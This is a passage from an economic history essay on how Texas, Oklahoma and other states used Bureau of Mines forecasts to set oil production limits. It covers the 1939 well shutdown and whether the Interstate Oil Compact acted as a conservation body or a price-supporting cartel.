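Each source had a weakness that the others partly offset. A refiner knew when it would shut a plant for repairs, which the Bureau's economists might not. But nothing obliged a company to buy what it had nominated, and many of the large buyers also produced oil, so they had an interest in the state's total. The Bureau had no oil to sell, and its state figures had to add up to a national total, while nominations in Texas and Oklahoma could together exceed what the country would use.

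A Justice Department staff memo, printed in 1967 by the House Subcommittee on Communications and Power, describes how the commissions handled stocks. The Texas Railroad Commission regularly asked buyers how much crude and refined product they held in storage and how much they wanted to hold. Commissions usually allowed slightly more production than they thought buyers needed, unless stocks were high.

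Suppose (with invented figures) that the Bureau's forecast for a state is 1,000,000 barrels a day, nominations come to 1,060,000, and buyers hold 3 million barrels more than they want. To clear that surplus in 60 days, the commission would set the total 50,000 barrels a day below whichever figure it trusted, at 950,000 using the forecast or 1,010,000 using the nominations. No formula determined which figure to use, so the commissioners had to judge, and a commissioner who wanted a higher or lower total could usually find a credible figure to support it.

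There were good reasons to err on the high side. A refinery that runs out of crude has to shut down, and restarting it is slow and expensive, while spare oil only takes up tank space for a while. A shortage could also have led the federal government to step in, because the Connally Act allowed it to suspend the act's ban on hot oil if state limits unduly burdened interstate commerce.

The total that came out of the hearing was only a ceiling. As the Justice Department memo points out, no state could make an interstate company buy its oil. If buyers took less than the total, producers could not sell the rest.

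Some states did not set a production total based on demand. Under their "common purchaser" laws, a pipeline company that bought oil from a field had to buy from every well in that field in proportion to the well's proper capacity. This served one purpose of prorationing, which was to protect small producers from losing their market to a neighbour who owned the pipeline. But buyers still determined the state's total output, so the state's commission had much less use for the Bureau's forecast. Before 1950, the states that set totals by market demand produced nearly two thirds of the country's oil.

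### From the state total to one well

In the early 1930s, Texas set equal production limits per well, which shrank as companies drilled more wells. The Railroad Commission's audit of East Texas for September 1934 put excess output at 3.65 barrels a day per well. That implies about 14,700 wells with an average limit of 29 barrels a day, down from 225 when the field reopened in 1931.

Texas later adopted a system that could adjust the production limits of thousands of wells with one number. Each well had a maximum daily rate that depended on its depth and how much land its owner had assigned to it. Every month the commission announced a number of producing days, and a well's allowable for the month was its maximum daily rate multiplied by that number.

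Some wells were exempt. Texas had promised minimum allowables to costly pumping wells since the early 1930s, and many stripper wells could not have produced much more than a small exempt amount anyway. The commission therefore had to subtract the expected output of the exempt wells before it could share out the rest. In symbols, the number of producing days was

*d* = *n* × (*T* − *E*) / *M*

where *n* is the number of days in the month, *T* the state's daily total, *E* the daily output of the exempt wells, and *M* the combined top daily rate of all the other wells.

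Suppose, again with invented figures, that in a 30-day month the state total is 1,000,000 barrels a day, exempt wells produce 200,000, and the remaining wells have a combined top rate of 2,000,000. The remaining wells share 800,000 barrels a day, or 40 percent of their top rate, so the commission announces 12 producing days. A well with a top rate of 100 barrels a day may produce 1,200 barrels that month. Libecap explains that the days were a full-time equivalent and that in practice firms ran their wells for part of each day.

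The exempt wells made every cut larger for the others. If the commission lowers the state total by 10 percent, to 900,000 barrels, the exempt wells still produce 200,000. The others share the remaining 700,000, which allows them 10.5 days of production, a cut of 12.5 percent. If the exempt wells had been producing 500,000 barrels, the same 100,000-barrel reduction would have cut the other wells' output by 20 percent.

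New drilling had a similar effect. If companies drill enough wells to raise the combined top rate from 2,000,000 to 2,500,000, the original 12 producing days fall to 9.6, even though the forecast and the state total stay the same. The producing-day system made it easy for the state to meet a target, but companies could still gain by drilling extra wells, as they had in East Texas.

The limits fell mainly on the wells that could produce oil most cheaply. A new well under high pressure might run at a fraction of its capacity so that an old "stripper" well, pumping a few barrels a day, could run without limit. The Justice Department memo lists the growing share of stripper output among the reasons that producers in states like Texas had begun to ask why they alone should bear the burden of stabilising the oil market.

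### How accurate the forecasts were

There is little evidence of how accurate the forecasts were, and the best of it covers only the first months. The staff's estimate of the number of cars in use over the first nine months of 1933 was off by 0.23 percent. Six weeks into the Bureau's first forecast period, October and November 1933, Swanson calculated that demand would probably differ from the forecast by no more than 0.25 percent.

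That would be an excellent result, but it was one forecast, the period was not over, and Swanson was assessing his own division's work while the government was defending the quotas in court. The figure was also national, and because driving habits change slowly, anyone with good records could have predicted national gasoline use fairly well a month ahead.

Predicting how much crude each state would need to produce was harder, because small changes in the assumptions could noticeably change the estimate. If Texas refineries had turned 45 percent of their crude into gasoline instead of 44, they would have needed about 11,700 fewer barrels a day. If East Coast refineries had bought 80 percent of their domestic crude from Texas instead of 84.57, the amount Texas needed to produce would have fallen by another 16,500 barrels a day. Together, these changes would have lowered that amount by about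 3 percent, even with a perfect national forecast.

The staff checked Texas's required output against the domestic crude needed by refineries in Texas and on the East Coast. They expected the two figures to be roughly equal because Texas's other trade flows tended to cancel out, and the difference was only 46,000 barrels for the month. This match offers limited reassurance because both figures relied on the same calculation of refinery needs. A mistake in the gasoline forecast would have affected both.

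According to the Justice Department memo, a group of federal departments concluded in 1962 that the available petroleum statistics were inadequate. By then, states had been using those statistics to help set monthly production limits for more than 25 years.

### Prediction or target?

Even a long run of accurate forecasts would not have shown that the Bureau was merely predicting demand. The quantity of oil people buy depends on its price, and the Bureau's 1933 method had no term for price. The method projected gasoline use from earlier use, adjusted for business conditions, and that earlier use reflected earlier prices. In effect, the Bureau estimated how much buyers would take if the price stayed about the same.

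The forecast is the quantity of oil that buyers will take at the current price. If the states limit their output to that quantity and stocks do not change, buyers will take exactly what the states produce at that price. The price therefore stays where it was, and the forecast turns out to be correct. The same is true for any starting price at which the states can produce enough oil, so the forecast cannot show whether the current price is too high.

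Suppose buyers take 2,500,000 barrels a day at $1 a barrel and 2,550,000 at 80 cents. (These figures are again invented.) If the price starts at $1, the Bureau forecasts 2,500,000, the states produce that amount, and the price stays at $1. If the price starts at 80 cents, the Bureau forecasts 2,550,000 and the price stays at 80 cents. Both forecasts are accurate, but buyers pay 25 percent more per barrel under the first.

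Drivers do not change their habits much within a month when the price of crude changes, so the Bureau could predict consumption well without considering price. For the same reason, a small surplus could lower the price sharply. In the example, once the storage tanks are full, an extra 2 percent of output lowers the price by a fifth. Because demand responded so little to price, the forecast looked like a neutral technical estimate and was also very useful for holding up the price.

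Buyers' nominations, the commission's second source of information, were also based on the current price, because each buyer nominated the amount it wanted at the price it was then offering. The companies that posted the price could raise it, and the next month's nominations and forecast would then be for the slightly smaller quantity that people would buy at the higher price. The states could therefore support a price without choosing one. The economists McKie and McDonald, quoted in the Justice Department memo, made this point about Texas, writing that its commission acted "passively to support the going price".

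The Bureau described its work in terms closer to coordination than to prediction. In 1933 its petroleum economists said that they served the public by helping the industry match production to demand and helping to ensure ample supplies. They called their result "required" production and adjusted it so that gasoline stocks would follow their normal seasonal pattern, a step that would be unnecessary in a pure prediction.

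The later titles sound more neutral. The Bureau of Mines kept the old series name for its *Forecast of demand for crude oil, July-Nov. 1947* (1947), but by its *Monthly petroleum forecast* (1948) the subject had become "market demand (consumption)". "Market demand" was the term used in state prorationing, and the Bureau was now explaining it as the amount of oil people would use, although the two are the same only at a given price.

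The national figure was mostly a prediction, since drivers would have used about the same amount of gasoline in December 1933 whatever one state did, but the state figures were much closer to targets. Texas could have produced far more than 888,000 barrels a day that month, as it had in May, so the Bureau's figure for Texas could be right only if someone held the state's producers to it.

In 1960 a small refiner in Kansas substantially cut the price it paid for crude, and the Kansas Corporation Commission ordered 40 fields to shut down completely. A commission that was only trying to predict demand would have left its limits alone or raised them slightly, since people buy more oil when it is cheaper. According to the Justice Department memo, states very rarely intervened so directly. They seldom needed to, because as long as buyers kept their posted prices steady, limits based on the forecast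 supported the price without mentioning it.

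## Why states followed forecasts that did not bind them

A state could ignore the Bureau's figure without breaking any law, and could leave the compact on sixty days' notice. Most of the large producing states limited their output anyway, partly because a large state could gain by holding back its oil. A small state could not gain this way, so it needed some other reason to limit output.

### What a state gains by cutting its own output

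Suppose a state produces *q* barrels out of a national total of *Q*, so that its share is *s* = *q* / *Q*. Let *P* be the price of oil and *R* the state's revenue. Let *e* be the price elasticity of demand without its minus sign, meaning the percentage by which buyers reduce their purchases when the price rises by 1 percent. If the other states hold their output fixed, then for small changes:

Δ*Q* / *Q* = *s* × Δ*q* / *q*

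Δ*P* / *P* = −(1 / *e*) × Δ*Q* / *Q* = −(*s* / *e*) × Δ*q* / *q*

Δ*R* / *R* = Δ*P* / *P* + Δ*q* / *q* = (1 − *s* / *e*) × Δ*q* / *q*

A cut makes Δ*q* negative, so a state that cuts alone takes in more money only if its market share, *s*, exceeds the elasticity of demand, *e*.

The table works this out for a cut of 1 percent and an elasticity of 0.2. The shares and the elasticity are illustrative.

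| State's share | Revenue if it cuts alone | Revenue if every state cuts | Revenue if all the others cut and it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | +1.0% | +4.0% | +3.0% |
| 19% | −0.05% | +4.0% | +4.05% |
| 2% | −0.9% | +4.0% | +4.9% |

The 40 percent state should cut regardless of what the others do. The 2 percent state gains most by free-riding, that is, by not cutting while the others do. Whether the 19 percent state cuts makes little difference to it. All three are better off with a joint cut than with no cut.

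The same formula shows how much a state could gain by exceeding its forecast. If the state with 2 percent of total output produces 10 percent more, the price falls by about 1 percent and the state's revenue rises by almost 9 percent.

The actual shares were close to these. Texas produced 36 percent of the country's oil in the first ten months of 1941, California 17 percent, Oklahoma 11 percent and Illinois 10 percent, according to *1941 petroleum* (2013), apparently a reposted yearbook article. With an elasticity of 0.2, only Texas would have gained by cutting alone.

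Even for Texas, that result depends on the other states holding their output fixed. If they raise it by *h* percent for every 1 percent rise in the price, the condition becomes

*s* > *e* + (1 − *s*) × *h*

For a state with a 40 percent share, the gain disappears once *h* reaches one third. Texas could therefore profit from limiting its output only if producers elsewhere did not fill most of the gap, so it had a strong interest in how much oil Oklahoma, Louisiana and Illinois allowed their producers to pump.

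The formula includes only revenue, so it understates the gain from a cut. A state that produces less also saves the cost of lifting the oil. If that cost is half the price, a cut raises profit whenever the state's share exceeds half the elasticity, so the state with a 19 percent share gains too. But the limits mainly restricted the wells that were cheapest to run, so the actual savings were probably modest.

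The formula also gives no value to a barrel left underground. Texas could sell next year what it did not sell this year, so a cut mainly delayed its revenue. But refiners who found another supplier might not come back. Buyers also respond more to a price change when they have years to adjust, so an elasticity of 0.2 may be about right for one year but too low for ten.

### Control of the wells and the ban on hot oil

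The arithmetic treats a state as a single seller, but Texas had thousands of producers, each with a tiny share of the market, and each gained by pumping more. Texas could act like a seller with 40 percent of the market only if it could control how much they pumped.

In early 1933 the Texas Railroad Commission could not enforce its limits on oil output. According to the Texas State Library and Archives Commission, saboteurs dynamited a pipeline three times in March, and a Texas House committee called the Railroad Commission "incompetent". A bill to take oil and gas regulation away from the Railroad Commission failed only after drunken supporters of the bill beat up a state senator and outraged his colleagues.

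Many of the producers who broke the limits needed the cash. According to *Historical Transformations in the Oil Price Regime*, they pumped at night, laid hidden pipelines and in at least one case dispensed oil from bathroom faucets. Two lawyers it quotes wrote in 1933 that a small operator usually borrowed much of his investment, had to repay it in the first three or four years, and owed an eighth of his gross income in royalties. A limit that would raise the price later did little to help an operator whose loan payments were due before then.

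The Connally Act of 1935 helped the states with this problem by making it a federal offence to ship hot oil across a state line. Most Texas oil went to refineries or customers in other states, so the ban made oil produced above the allowable much harder to sell. The federal government enforced whatever limit the state had set.

This also helped the states rely on each other. Oklahoma had no inspectors in East Texas and no way to punish a Texas producer. If federal agents stopped hot oil at the border, Oklahoma could be more confident that the Texas allowable was close to what Texas shipped.

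But oil was hot only if it exceeded a state limit, so producers in a state without one could legally ship as much as they liked. The Connally Act therefore helped willing states enforce their limits but put no pressure on unwilling states to set any. Phenomenal World's *Hot Oil* (2020) explains that the federal government was left with policing state limits because state interests had blocked direct federal control.

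### The threat of federal control

State officials had reason to think that the federal government might take over if they failed to limit output themselves. It had already set their quotas in 1934, and powerful members of Congress wanted to make those quotas permanent. A governor who disliked sharing control with Oklahoma might still prefer it to federal control under Harold Ickes. For a small state, this threat changes the calculation in the table. Free-riding benefits the state only while the joint limits last, and if their collapse would bring federal quotas, it might lose both the high price and control of its own wells.

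The threat of federal control was strongest when the states negotiated the compact, and it faded soon afterwards. Ely wrote in 1936 that the federal-control bills were no longer on Congress's calendar. The Supreme Court had treated mining and manufacturing as local matters in the *Schechter* case and again in a ruling on farm policy, so Congress might not have had the power to set quotas.

Texas, Oklahoma and Kansas kept their limits in 1936, when the limits should have weakened if fear of federal intervention had been the main thing that held the states together. This suggests that fear was not the whole explanation. The evidence is not decisive, because the Supreme Court began to take a broader view of federal power over commerce in 1937, and officials may have expected the threat to return.

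### A common figure and regular contact

Without the Bureau's forecast, the states would have had to bargain over their shares, and each could have argued for a larger one. Texas had the reserves, Oklahoma had the older industry, and Kansas had many high-cost wells to protect. The forecast gave them a division that none of them had proposed, so a commissioner in Oklahoma City could accept it without appearing to give in to Texas.

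The figure also made it easy to see which states were exceeding it. Once everyone knew the Bureau expected a state to supply, say, 500,000 barrels a day, output of 560,000 needed an explanation. *The Political Economy of Crude Oil Cartelization in the United States, 1933–1972* cites a trade journal of July 27, 1939, on the pressure compact members faced to conform to the output rules. The only sanction was embarrassment, along with the possibility that the other states would give up their own limits.

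That possibility was a stronger threat against some states than against others. Under the joint cut of 1 percent, a 2 percent state that stays out earns 4.9 percent more instead of 4 percent more. If the others then abandon their cuts, it loses the entire gain from the next month on, so it would do better to join. But the others would still earn about 3.9 percent more without its help, and by abandoning their cuts they would give that up to punish an extra gain of less than 1 percent. A small state could reasonably guess that they would not abandon them.

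Meetings could not solve this problem, but they helped officials who were willing to hold back only if others did, and who needed to know quickly what the others were doing. The Compact Commission and the monthly hearings in Austin brought the same people together often enough that they could ask each other directly. The August 1939 shutdown left a file of their telegrams.

### Illinois

Illinois ratified the compact in 1935, when it produced little oil. Pure Oil's geologists then found signs of oil in the south of the state, and early in 1937 the company began buying leases, which other companies noticed. By August 1, 1939, the new Illinois fields were producing 300,000 barrels a day. In the spring of 1940 Time magazine put the state's output at about 430,000, slightly more than Oklahoma's and about 30 percent of that of Texas.

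The state had no effective limit on output, and Time described its production as "unfettered as a cornfield crow". The compact did not require a limit, since its members had promised only to prevent physical waste.

Humble Oil, the largest buyer of crude in Texas, argued that Illinois was not doing even that. Humble's president, H. C. Wiess, wrote in an advertisement in The Jacksboro Gazette (1939), a Texas newspaper, that producers were wasting most of the "flood of oil from Illinois and Louisiana", in violation of conservation principles. If he was right, Illinois was breaking its promise to the other members, who could only complain.

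Wiess was not a neutral witness. He was defending an unpopular price cut, and Humble had lost 10,000 barrels a day of business to Illinois crude since April. Humble also belonged to Standard Oil of New Jersey, whose subsidiary Carter was one of the big producers in Illinois. Shell and the Texas Corporation also produced oil there. Companies that operated under allowables in one state pumped freely in another, so the difference was due more to the states' rules than to the companies' attitudes.

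The share formula predicts the Illinois policy fairly well. In August 1939 the state's new fields produced about 9 percent of the country's oil. With an elasticity of 0.2, a cut of 1 percent by Illinois alone would have reduced its revenue by more than half a percent. By the spring of 1940 its share was about 12 percent, still well below the 20 percent above which a cut would have raised revenue. Illinois farmers were also buying new cars with money from the boom, and a governor who slowed it would have had to justify doing so to help Texas.

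The free-riding was worse because the fields were close to pipelines, railways and the Midwestern refineries that had been buying from Oklahoma and Kansas. *Oil and Gas Developments in Oklahoma in 1939* reports that crude shipments from those two states to the northeastern consuming centres fell from 397,000 barrels a day in 1938 to 314,000 in 1939, and that Oklahoma's producers bore most of the loss.

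Oklahoma's total output averaged 608,000 barrels a day in 1937, then fell to 463,000 in 1938 and 421,000 in 1939. Illinois did not cause all of that decline, since national consumption fell in 1938 and most Oklahoma fields were by then producing about as fast as efficient operation allowed. Kansas competed for the same customers, but its output fell only from slightly over 59 million barrels in 1938 to 57.9 million in 1939 (Ver Wiebe, *Kansas Oil and Gas during 1939*, 1940).

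The other states kept their limits even as Illinois produced more. Texas cut again in the spring of 1940, setting its allowable for May at 1,421,176 barrels a day. Illinois had added about 130,000 barrels a day since August, so Texas would have needed a cut of around 9 percent just to offset the increase. Illinois could keep raising its output because its neighbours had too much to lose by retaliating.

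The natural decline of Illinois's oil fields achieved some of the reduction in output that the compact could not. Geologists expected the state's output to fall to about 350,000 barrels a day unless drillers found more oil, and by 1941, when it accounted for a tenth of national production, it was probably producing no more than about 400,000. Libecap notes that fear of federal intervention helped persuade Illinois firms to support stricter state legislation. This is the best specific evidence that the federal threat changed behaviour after 1935.

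### California

California signed the compact at Dallas in February 1935 but did not ratify it. It had no law letting a state commission set allowables, because voters had rejected the bill its legislature passed in 1931. Producers there limited output voluntarily, and a committee of the larger companies suggested how much each field should produce.

The arrangement was fragile. In the mid-1930s Standard Oil of California bought about 15 percent of its crude from independent producers, at an average of $1 a barrel. Time reported that the company cut its offer to 60 cents for some grades and 50 cents for others, which immediately broke up the voluntary committee. Buyers elsewhere raised their prices by up to 15 cents, the first change from the $1 level since September 1933. California was the only state without an increase, and Time said it had replaced East Texas as the industry's "sore spot".

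By 1939 the voluntary system was working better. On June 1 the producers adopted a new uniform method of allocation, and output fell at once. *Developments in California Oil Industry during 1939* (Wilhelm, 1940) gives California's average production for the year as 612,945 barrels a day, against market demand of 628,845. Producers met the difference by drawing about 6 million barrels from storage. California thus kept its output 2.5 percent below demand for a year without legal limits, while a member of the compact was flooding the Midwest with oil.

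California's position was unusual, though. Libecap points out that it served a separate West Coast market until after the Second World War. Its share of that market was close to 100 percent, so by the formula its producers as a group gained from restraint regardless of what Texas did. They struggled to control each other, and an agreement with Oklahoma would not have helped with that. The separate market may be one reason California did not ratify, and it certainly helps explain why the other states could tolerate its absence. If California had shipped large amounts of crude to the East Coast, they would have found an unregulated producer of its size much harder to tolerate than Illinois.

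### The shutdown of August 1939

The hardest test of cooperation came in the summer of 1939. Texas was already limiting output under a June 19 order that closed its wells on nearly every weekend from July to September, but growing quantities of oil were selling below the prices that the large buyers posted. Humble counted 218,920 barrels a day of this oil in Texas, Louisiana and Arkansas on August 1, in addition to the 300,000 from Illinois.

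On August 10 Sinclair-Prairie, another large buyer, cut its price by 20 cents a barrel in Texas, New Mexico, Oklahoma and Kansas. Several smaller buyers followed. The next day Humble cut its prices in Texas and New Mexico by 5 to 32 cents, with an average cut of 18.5 cents. Humble said it bought 251,000 barrels a day and could not keep paying more than its competitors. It also produced 133,000 barrels a day, so the lower price hurt it too.

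The Railroad Commission reacted within days. On August 14 it ordered all 87,000 oil wells in Texas to shut for 15 days, starting at 7 a.m. on August 15. It was the first time Texas had closed all its oil fields. *Oil Wells to Close* (1939), a wire report in New Zealand's Gisborne Herald, described the order as a protest against the price cuts.

Oklahoma, Kansas and Arkansas acted almost at once. The New Mexico commission signed its order at 10:52 p.m. on August 16, to take effect at seven the next morning. The first five states to act produced about two thirds of the country's oil and wanted a price of a dollar a barrel, according to *Closing of Oil Wells*, another wire report. Louisiana joined on August 18, bringing the number of idle wells to more than 140,000.

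| State | Ratified the compact in 1935 | Shut its wells in August 1939 |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | Yes | Yes |
| Oklahoma | Yes | Yes |
| Kansas | Yes | Yes |
| New Mexico | Yes | Yes |
| Illinois | Yes | No |
| Colorado | Yes | No |
| Arkansas | No | Yes |
| Louisiana | No | Yes |
| California | No | No |

The official orders did not mention a price. The Texas order said that waste was imminent and that the commission needed time to measure well pressures and study evaporation from storage tanks. New Mexico's order referred only to the "unstable condition of the petroleum industry".

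People were more candid about prices in private. The correspondence of the New Mexico Oil Conservation Commission (1939) includes an August 29 letter from Robert Hardwicke, a Fort Worth oil lawyer who had just attended a Railroad Commission meeting in Austin. He wrote that the Texas commissioners and the compact's members had been "very much interested in prices", and wondered how the members felt when they read the compact's disclaimer about price fixing. Carl Livingston, the New Mexico commission's attorney, replied that his state's law defined production above reasonable market demand as waste, so an order to stop it prevented waste by definition.

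The same letters show how suspicious the states were of each other. By August 18, three days into the shutdown, people in other states had heard that Texas was quietly letting some wells run. Ernest Thompson, a Texas commissioner and chairman of the Compact Commission, telegraphed the governor of New Mexico to deny it. He said Texas had exempted only wells that would flood if they stopped and wells that supplied household gas where no other source was easily available. He asked the governor to pass this on to New Mexico's regulators.

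Thompson evidently thought that New Mexico might reopen if it believed the rumour. New Mexico had its own exceptions to the shutdown. On August 22 it authorised two officials to approve them, and told Humble, Shell, Gulf and other companies that the same two men could allow pipelines to carry oil from the exempted wells. The state could enforce the shutdown more easily by checking a few pipelines than by checking every well.

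At a hearing in Santa Fe on August 31, O. D. Crites, who managed crude oil purchases for Shell, said that national output had fallen to 1,423,000 barrels a day in the week ending August 26. Refineries were still processing 3,475,000 barrels a day, and Crites estimated that the country was using up its crude stocks at about 2 million barrels a day. Stocks had stood at 267.5 million barrels on August 12. He expected them to be down to between 237 and 240 million, which he thought was about the safe minimum (New Mexico Oil Conservation Commission, *Hearing Before the Oil Conservation Commission of the State of New Mexico*, 1939).

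Refiners had therefore kept working by drawing oil from their tanks, and drivers noticed nothing. Gasoline stocks fell by only 1.3 million barrels that week, a normal decline for the season, and remained higher than a year earlier. The shutdown still put pressure on buyers because they could not rely on stored oil for long. The states could not have continued the shutdown much longer either, since a shortage would have angered the public and given Congress a reason to intervene.

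Crites recommended that New Mexico resume production at a reduced rate. The commission let the shutdown expire on September 1 and set the September allowable at 97,000 barrels a day. It issued a separate order for 3,000 barrels a day of exports.

The shutdown was probably a good bargain for the producers who took part. If the price had been $1 before an 18.5-cent cut, a producer who shut for 15 days would have given up 15 days of sales at 81.5 cents, or $12.23 for each barrel of daily output. If the shutdown restored the old price, the extra 18.5 cents a barrel would have made up that loss in 66 days, even without counting the oil still in the ground.

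Prices recovered, but it is uncertain how much the shutdown contributed. By August 17 one refiner, which bought only 3,500 barrels a day, had raised its price by 20 percent, according to the Nelson Evening Mail's *Closing Down of Oil Wells* (1939). By December 1 crude prices east of California had "risen considerably" and crude stocks were near their minimum, according to *1939* (2013), apparently another reposted yearbook article. Germany had invaded Poland on the day New Mexico's wells reopened, so buyers were also preparing for a war. The fall in stocks clearly came from the shutdown, and lower stocks would have supported the price with or without the war.

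The shutdown did not solve the underlying problem. National output for 1939 was still 1,256 million barrels, 3.4 percent more than in 1938. Zavoico (1940), in *The Petroleum Industry*, thought it would have set a record without the two-week shutdown. By the following spring, gasoline stocks were 44 percent above their September low. *Time* magazine blamed Illinois above all, but also a drop of about 20 percent in exports and a long winter, in which refiners made extra gasoline as a by-product of heating oil.

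### The compact, Texas or Washington?

Libecap credits the Interstate Oil Compact with successfully handling the surge in supply of 1938 and 1939, when the country's known reserves rose by more than 36 percent. This fairly describes what the member states achieved together, but it is less convincing as a claim about the agreement itself. Illinois and Colorado belonged to the compact but did not shut their wells, while Arkansas and Louisiana, which had not ratified it in 1935, shut theirs. The Compact Commission could not order a shutdown and had no money to compensate anyone for joining one.

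The compact did make cooperation easier. Thompson signed his telegram as its chairman, and its members met in Austin during the shutdown. New Mexico sent its order to officials in Texas and Oklahoma within a day or two of signing it, and had already received Oklahoma's order. These contacts helped states that wanted to limit output check that the others were doing the same. They had no visible effect on Illinois, which did not want to limit its output.

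Texas's leadership fits the events better. Texas acted first, and it was the only state large enough to expect a gain from acting alone. A small state that shut its wells first would have lost sales and hardly changed the price. Once Texas had taken more than a third of the country's oil off the market, the other states could join an effort that had a good chance of working.

Libecap argues that political pressure prevented Texas from serving as a swing producer, which varies its own output to keep the group's total at the desired level. *Political Constraints on Government Cartelization* (2001) likewise finds that Texas had only limited room to adjust its total. Texas producers and the towns that depended on them would not accept repeated cuts while Oklahoma and Louisiana kept pumping. The other states needed Thompson to start the cuts, but he needed them to join almost as much.

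Leadership also doesn't explain why New Mexico joined. Its allowable was about 3 percent of national output, so according to the formula it should have kept selling while the others shut down. It most likely joined because the price cuts had hit its own producers directly. Sinclair-Prairie and Humble had both cut their prices in New Mexico, and much of the state's oil went to the same companies that bought in Texas. If Texas had reopened in protest at New Mexico's free-riding, New Mexico would have been left with the lower price. Thompson was eager to deny a rumour, which suggests that both governments thought the shutdown could end this way.

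The federal threat explains less of what happened in August. During the shutdown, federal investigators were examining Humble for possible antitrust violations. This was a risk for Humble, which had cut its prices, but it did not threaten states that failed to limit their wells. If anything, fear of Washington should have made the states more cautious about closing wells, because six governments doing so after a price cut gave Congress strong evidence of price fixing. Their fear of federal interference shows in the wording of the orders, which referred only to waste and the condition of the industry.

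Apart from any fear or loyalty, the states that shut their wells all sold into the market where the price had just fallen, and their officials had the legal power to stop production. California did not sell into that market, and its officials had no such power. Illinois sold into the same market as the states that shut down but had no working system of allowables, so even if Thompson had persuaded its governor, no official there could have ordered the wells shut.

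## Conservation body or cartel: the evidence

Defenders of the oil compact credited it with saving billions of barrels, while critics called it a cartel. The two sides were often arguing about different things, because the compact could have reduced physical waste whether or not the producing states also held up the price of oil. If the states did hold up the price, they could have done it through the compact or by setting their limits in parallel.

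| Claim | Evidence for it would be | Evidence against it would be |
|---|---|---|
| The compact reduced physical waste | States changed their laws because of the Compact Commission's work and then recovered more of their oil | Practice improved for other reasons, or varied widely among members |
| The states held up the price | Commissions kept cheap oil off the market, and prices stayed steady when new fields came in | The limits were no tighter than the reservoirs required |
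| The compact organised the limits | States set their allowables to suit the Commission's decisions | Non-members limited output and many members did not |

### Physical waste

In April 1967 Hale Boggs, a Louisiana congressman, told the House Subcommittee on Communications and Power that the compact had saved more than 15 billion barrels of oil. That would average nearly 1.3 million barrels a day over 32 years. Boggs did not explain how he got the figure, and he was hardly neutral, since oil and gas supplied more than half of his state's revenue.

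Nobody could have calculated the saving with much confidence, because estimates of how much oil producers had recovered before the compact differed. At the 1978 hearing of the House Subcommittee on Energy and Power, Representative Richard Ottinger said that the average reservoir had yielded less than 10 percent of its oil. The Attorney General used a different measure in 1957, writing that production had risen from about 20–40 percent of a well's "potential" to 80 percent.

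The Commission's effect on state laws is easier to trace. Its legal committee drafted a model conservation law, and Governor Paul Johnson of Mississippi, the Commission's chairman, said that New York, Ohio, Idaho and Iowa passed almost identical laws in the mid-1960s. These states produced little or no oil, so the laws cannot have saved much oil.

A review the Commission finished in December 1964 mattered more. Interior Secretary Stewart Udall had asked the Commission to examine how state regulation affected the industry, and eight governors oversaw the work. Richard Byrd, the Commission's lawyer, told Congress in 1967 that several states had changed their laws in response. Kansas and two or three others had adopted compulsory unitization, which forces the owners of a field to operate it as a single unit and share the output.

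Unitization removes the reason for wasteful pumping by giving owners fixed shares of a field's output, so that none can gain by draining a neighbour's oil. A body devoted to preventing waste would have wanted unitization everywhere, but Kansas adopted it only after 32 years as a member of the Compact. The Justice Department's staff wrote in 1967 that concern for individual property rights had kept many states from requiring unitization, and that reservoir management was still far from ideal.

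Libecap and Wiggins, in *The Influence of Private Contractual Failure on Regulation*, found striking differences in unitization between federal lands, Oklahoma and Texas. Both states had belonged to the compact from the start and had made the same promises to prevent waste. Membership therefore left plenty of room for a state's own politics to determine how its fields were run.

The Commission also worked on problems that had little to do with the price of oil. Many wells bring up salt water, which producers used to store in earthen pits or release into streams. The Commission urged states to require producers to inject it deep underground, and by 1962 Kansas producers were disposing of 98 percent of their salt water that way.

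In the same 1957 report, the Attorney General credited the Commission's promotional work with a good deal of the industry's improvement since the early 1930s, including the decline of gas flaring. Ten years later, his department's staff wrote that regulation had reduced flaring at first, but that the growing market for natural gas had done so more efficiently. Some economists also thought that producers' awareness of the money they lost through waste would do more for conservation than legal compulsion. The Commission probably helped spread good practice, but the evidence does not show how much of the improvement would have happened without it.

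By 1978 the Commission's own officials had trouble pointing to recent results. Representative John Dingell asked what the Commission had done in the past two or three years about the kinds of waste listed in Article III, and complained that it had mentioned none of them in its account of its activities. Byrd replied that the list described the states' duties, and cited the Commission's help to Wyoming with gas flaring. He had already told the subcommittee that more and more of the Commission's work was helping federal agencies.

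### Three million idle barrels a day

Governor Johnson's 1967 statement contains strong, though unintended, evidence on the price question. He said that the member states could produce some 3 million more barrels a day "without waste". At the end of 1964 the country had just under 600,000 producing wells, which averaged 12.9 barrels a day each, or about 7.7 million barrels a day in total. The idle capacity therefore equaled nearly two fifths of national output.

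Johnson presented this capacity as a benefit of conservation, because the country could draw on it in an emergency, as it had in the Second World War, the Korean War and the Suez crisis. The Justice Department's staff agreed that keeping some capacity in reserve seemed justified.

But if the wells could have produced the extra oil without waste, the states were not holding it back to protect the reservoirs. A well's maximum efficient rate is the fastest it can produce without reducing the total amount of oil recovered. A limit set at that rate prevents physical waste in the reservoir, so a lower limit needs another justification, such as national defence, the survival of stripper wells or the price of oil.

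Competing producers would not normally leave cheap wells idle while more expensive ones kept running. Justice Department staff concluded in the memo that the controls allowed higher prices than would normally have prevailed without them, but did not estimate how much higher.

### Libecap's evidence on prices

In *The Political Economy of Crude Oil Cartelization in the United States, 1933–1972*, Gary Libecap treats the system as a government-sponsored cartel. He compared the Bureau of Mines' demand estimates with its production figures, both from its yearbooks for 1934 to 1973, to see how closely output followed the forecasts. He used the prices that large buyers posted, taken from the American Petroleum Institute and a trade journal.

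He concluded that the states raised nominal prices (those not adjusted for inflation) and kept them steadier than earlier private efforts had. Prices were much more volatile between 1913 and 1933 than afterwards.

A simple comparison of the two periods could mislead, because the discoveries before 1933 may have been larger relative to the country's reserves. Libecap acknowledged this but pointed to two later jumps in reserves that did not cause prices to collapse. One was the jump of 1938 and 1939, and the other, of nearly 32 percent, came between 1969 and 1970, after the discovery of oil on Alaska's North Slope.

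The Alaskan case is weak evidence because producers could not ship large amounts of North Slope oil until a pipeline opened in 1977. The discovery could not have flooded the market in 1970 even if no state had limited its output. The jump in Illinois output in 1938 and 1939 is a better test, since that oil was already reaching refineries. But prices did fall in August 1939, and they recovered only after six states had shut their wells and war had begun in Europe.

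The price data call for caution for other reasons too. Federal controls held crude prices down during the Second World War, making them look stable for reasons unrelated to the states' limits. Posted prices can also hide discounts, as they did in the summer of 1939. Libecap used posted prices because records of actual spot sales were generally unavailable, and he thought posted and spot prices followed the same general path.

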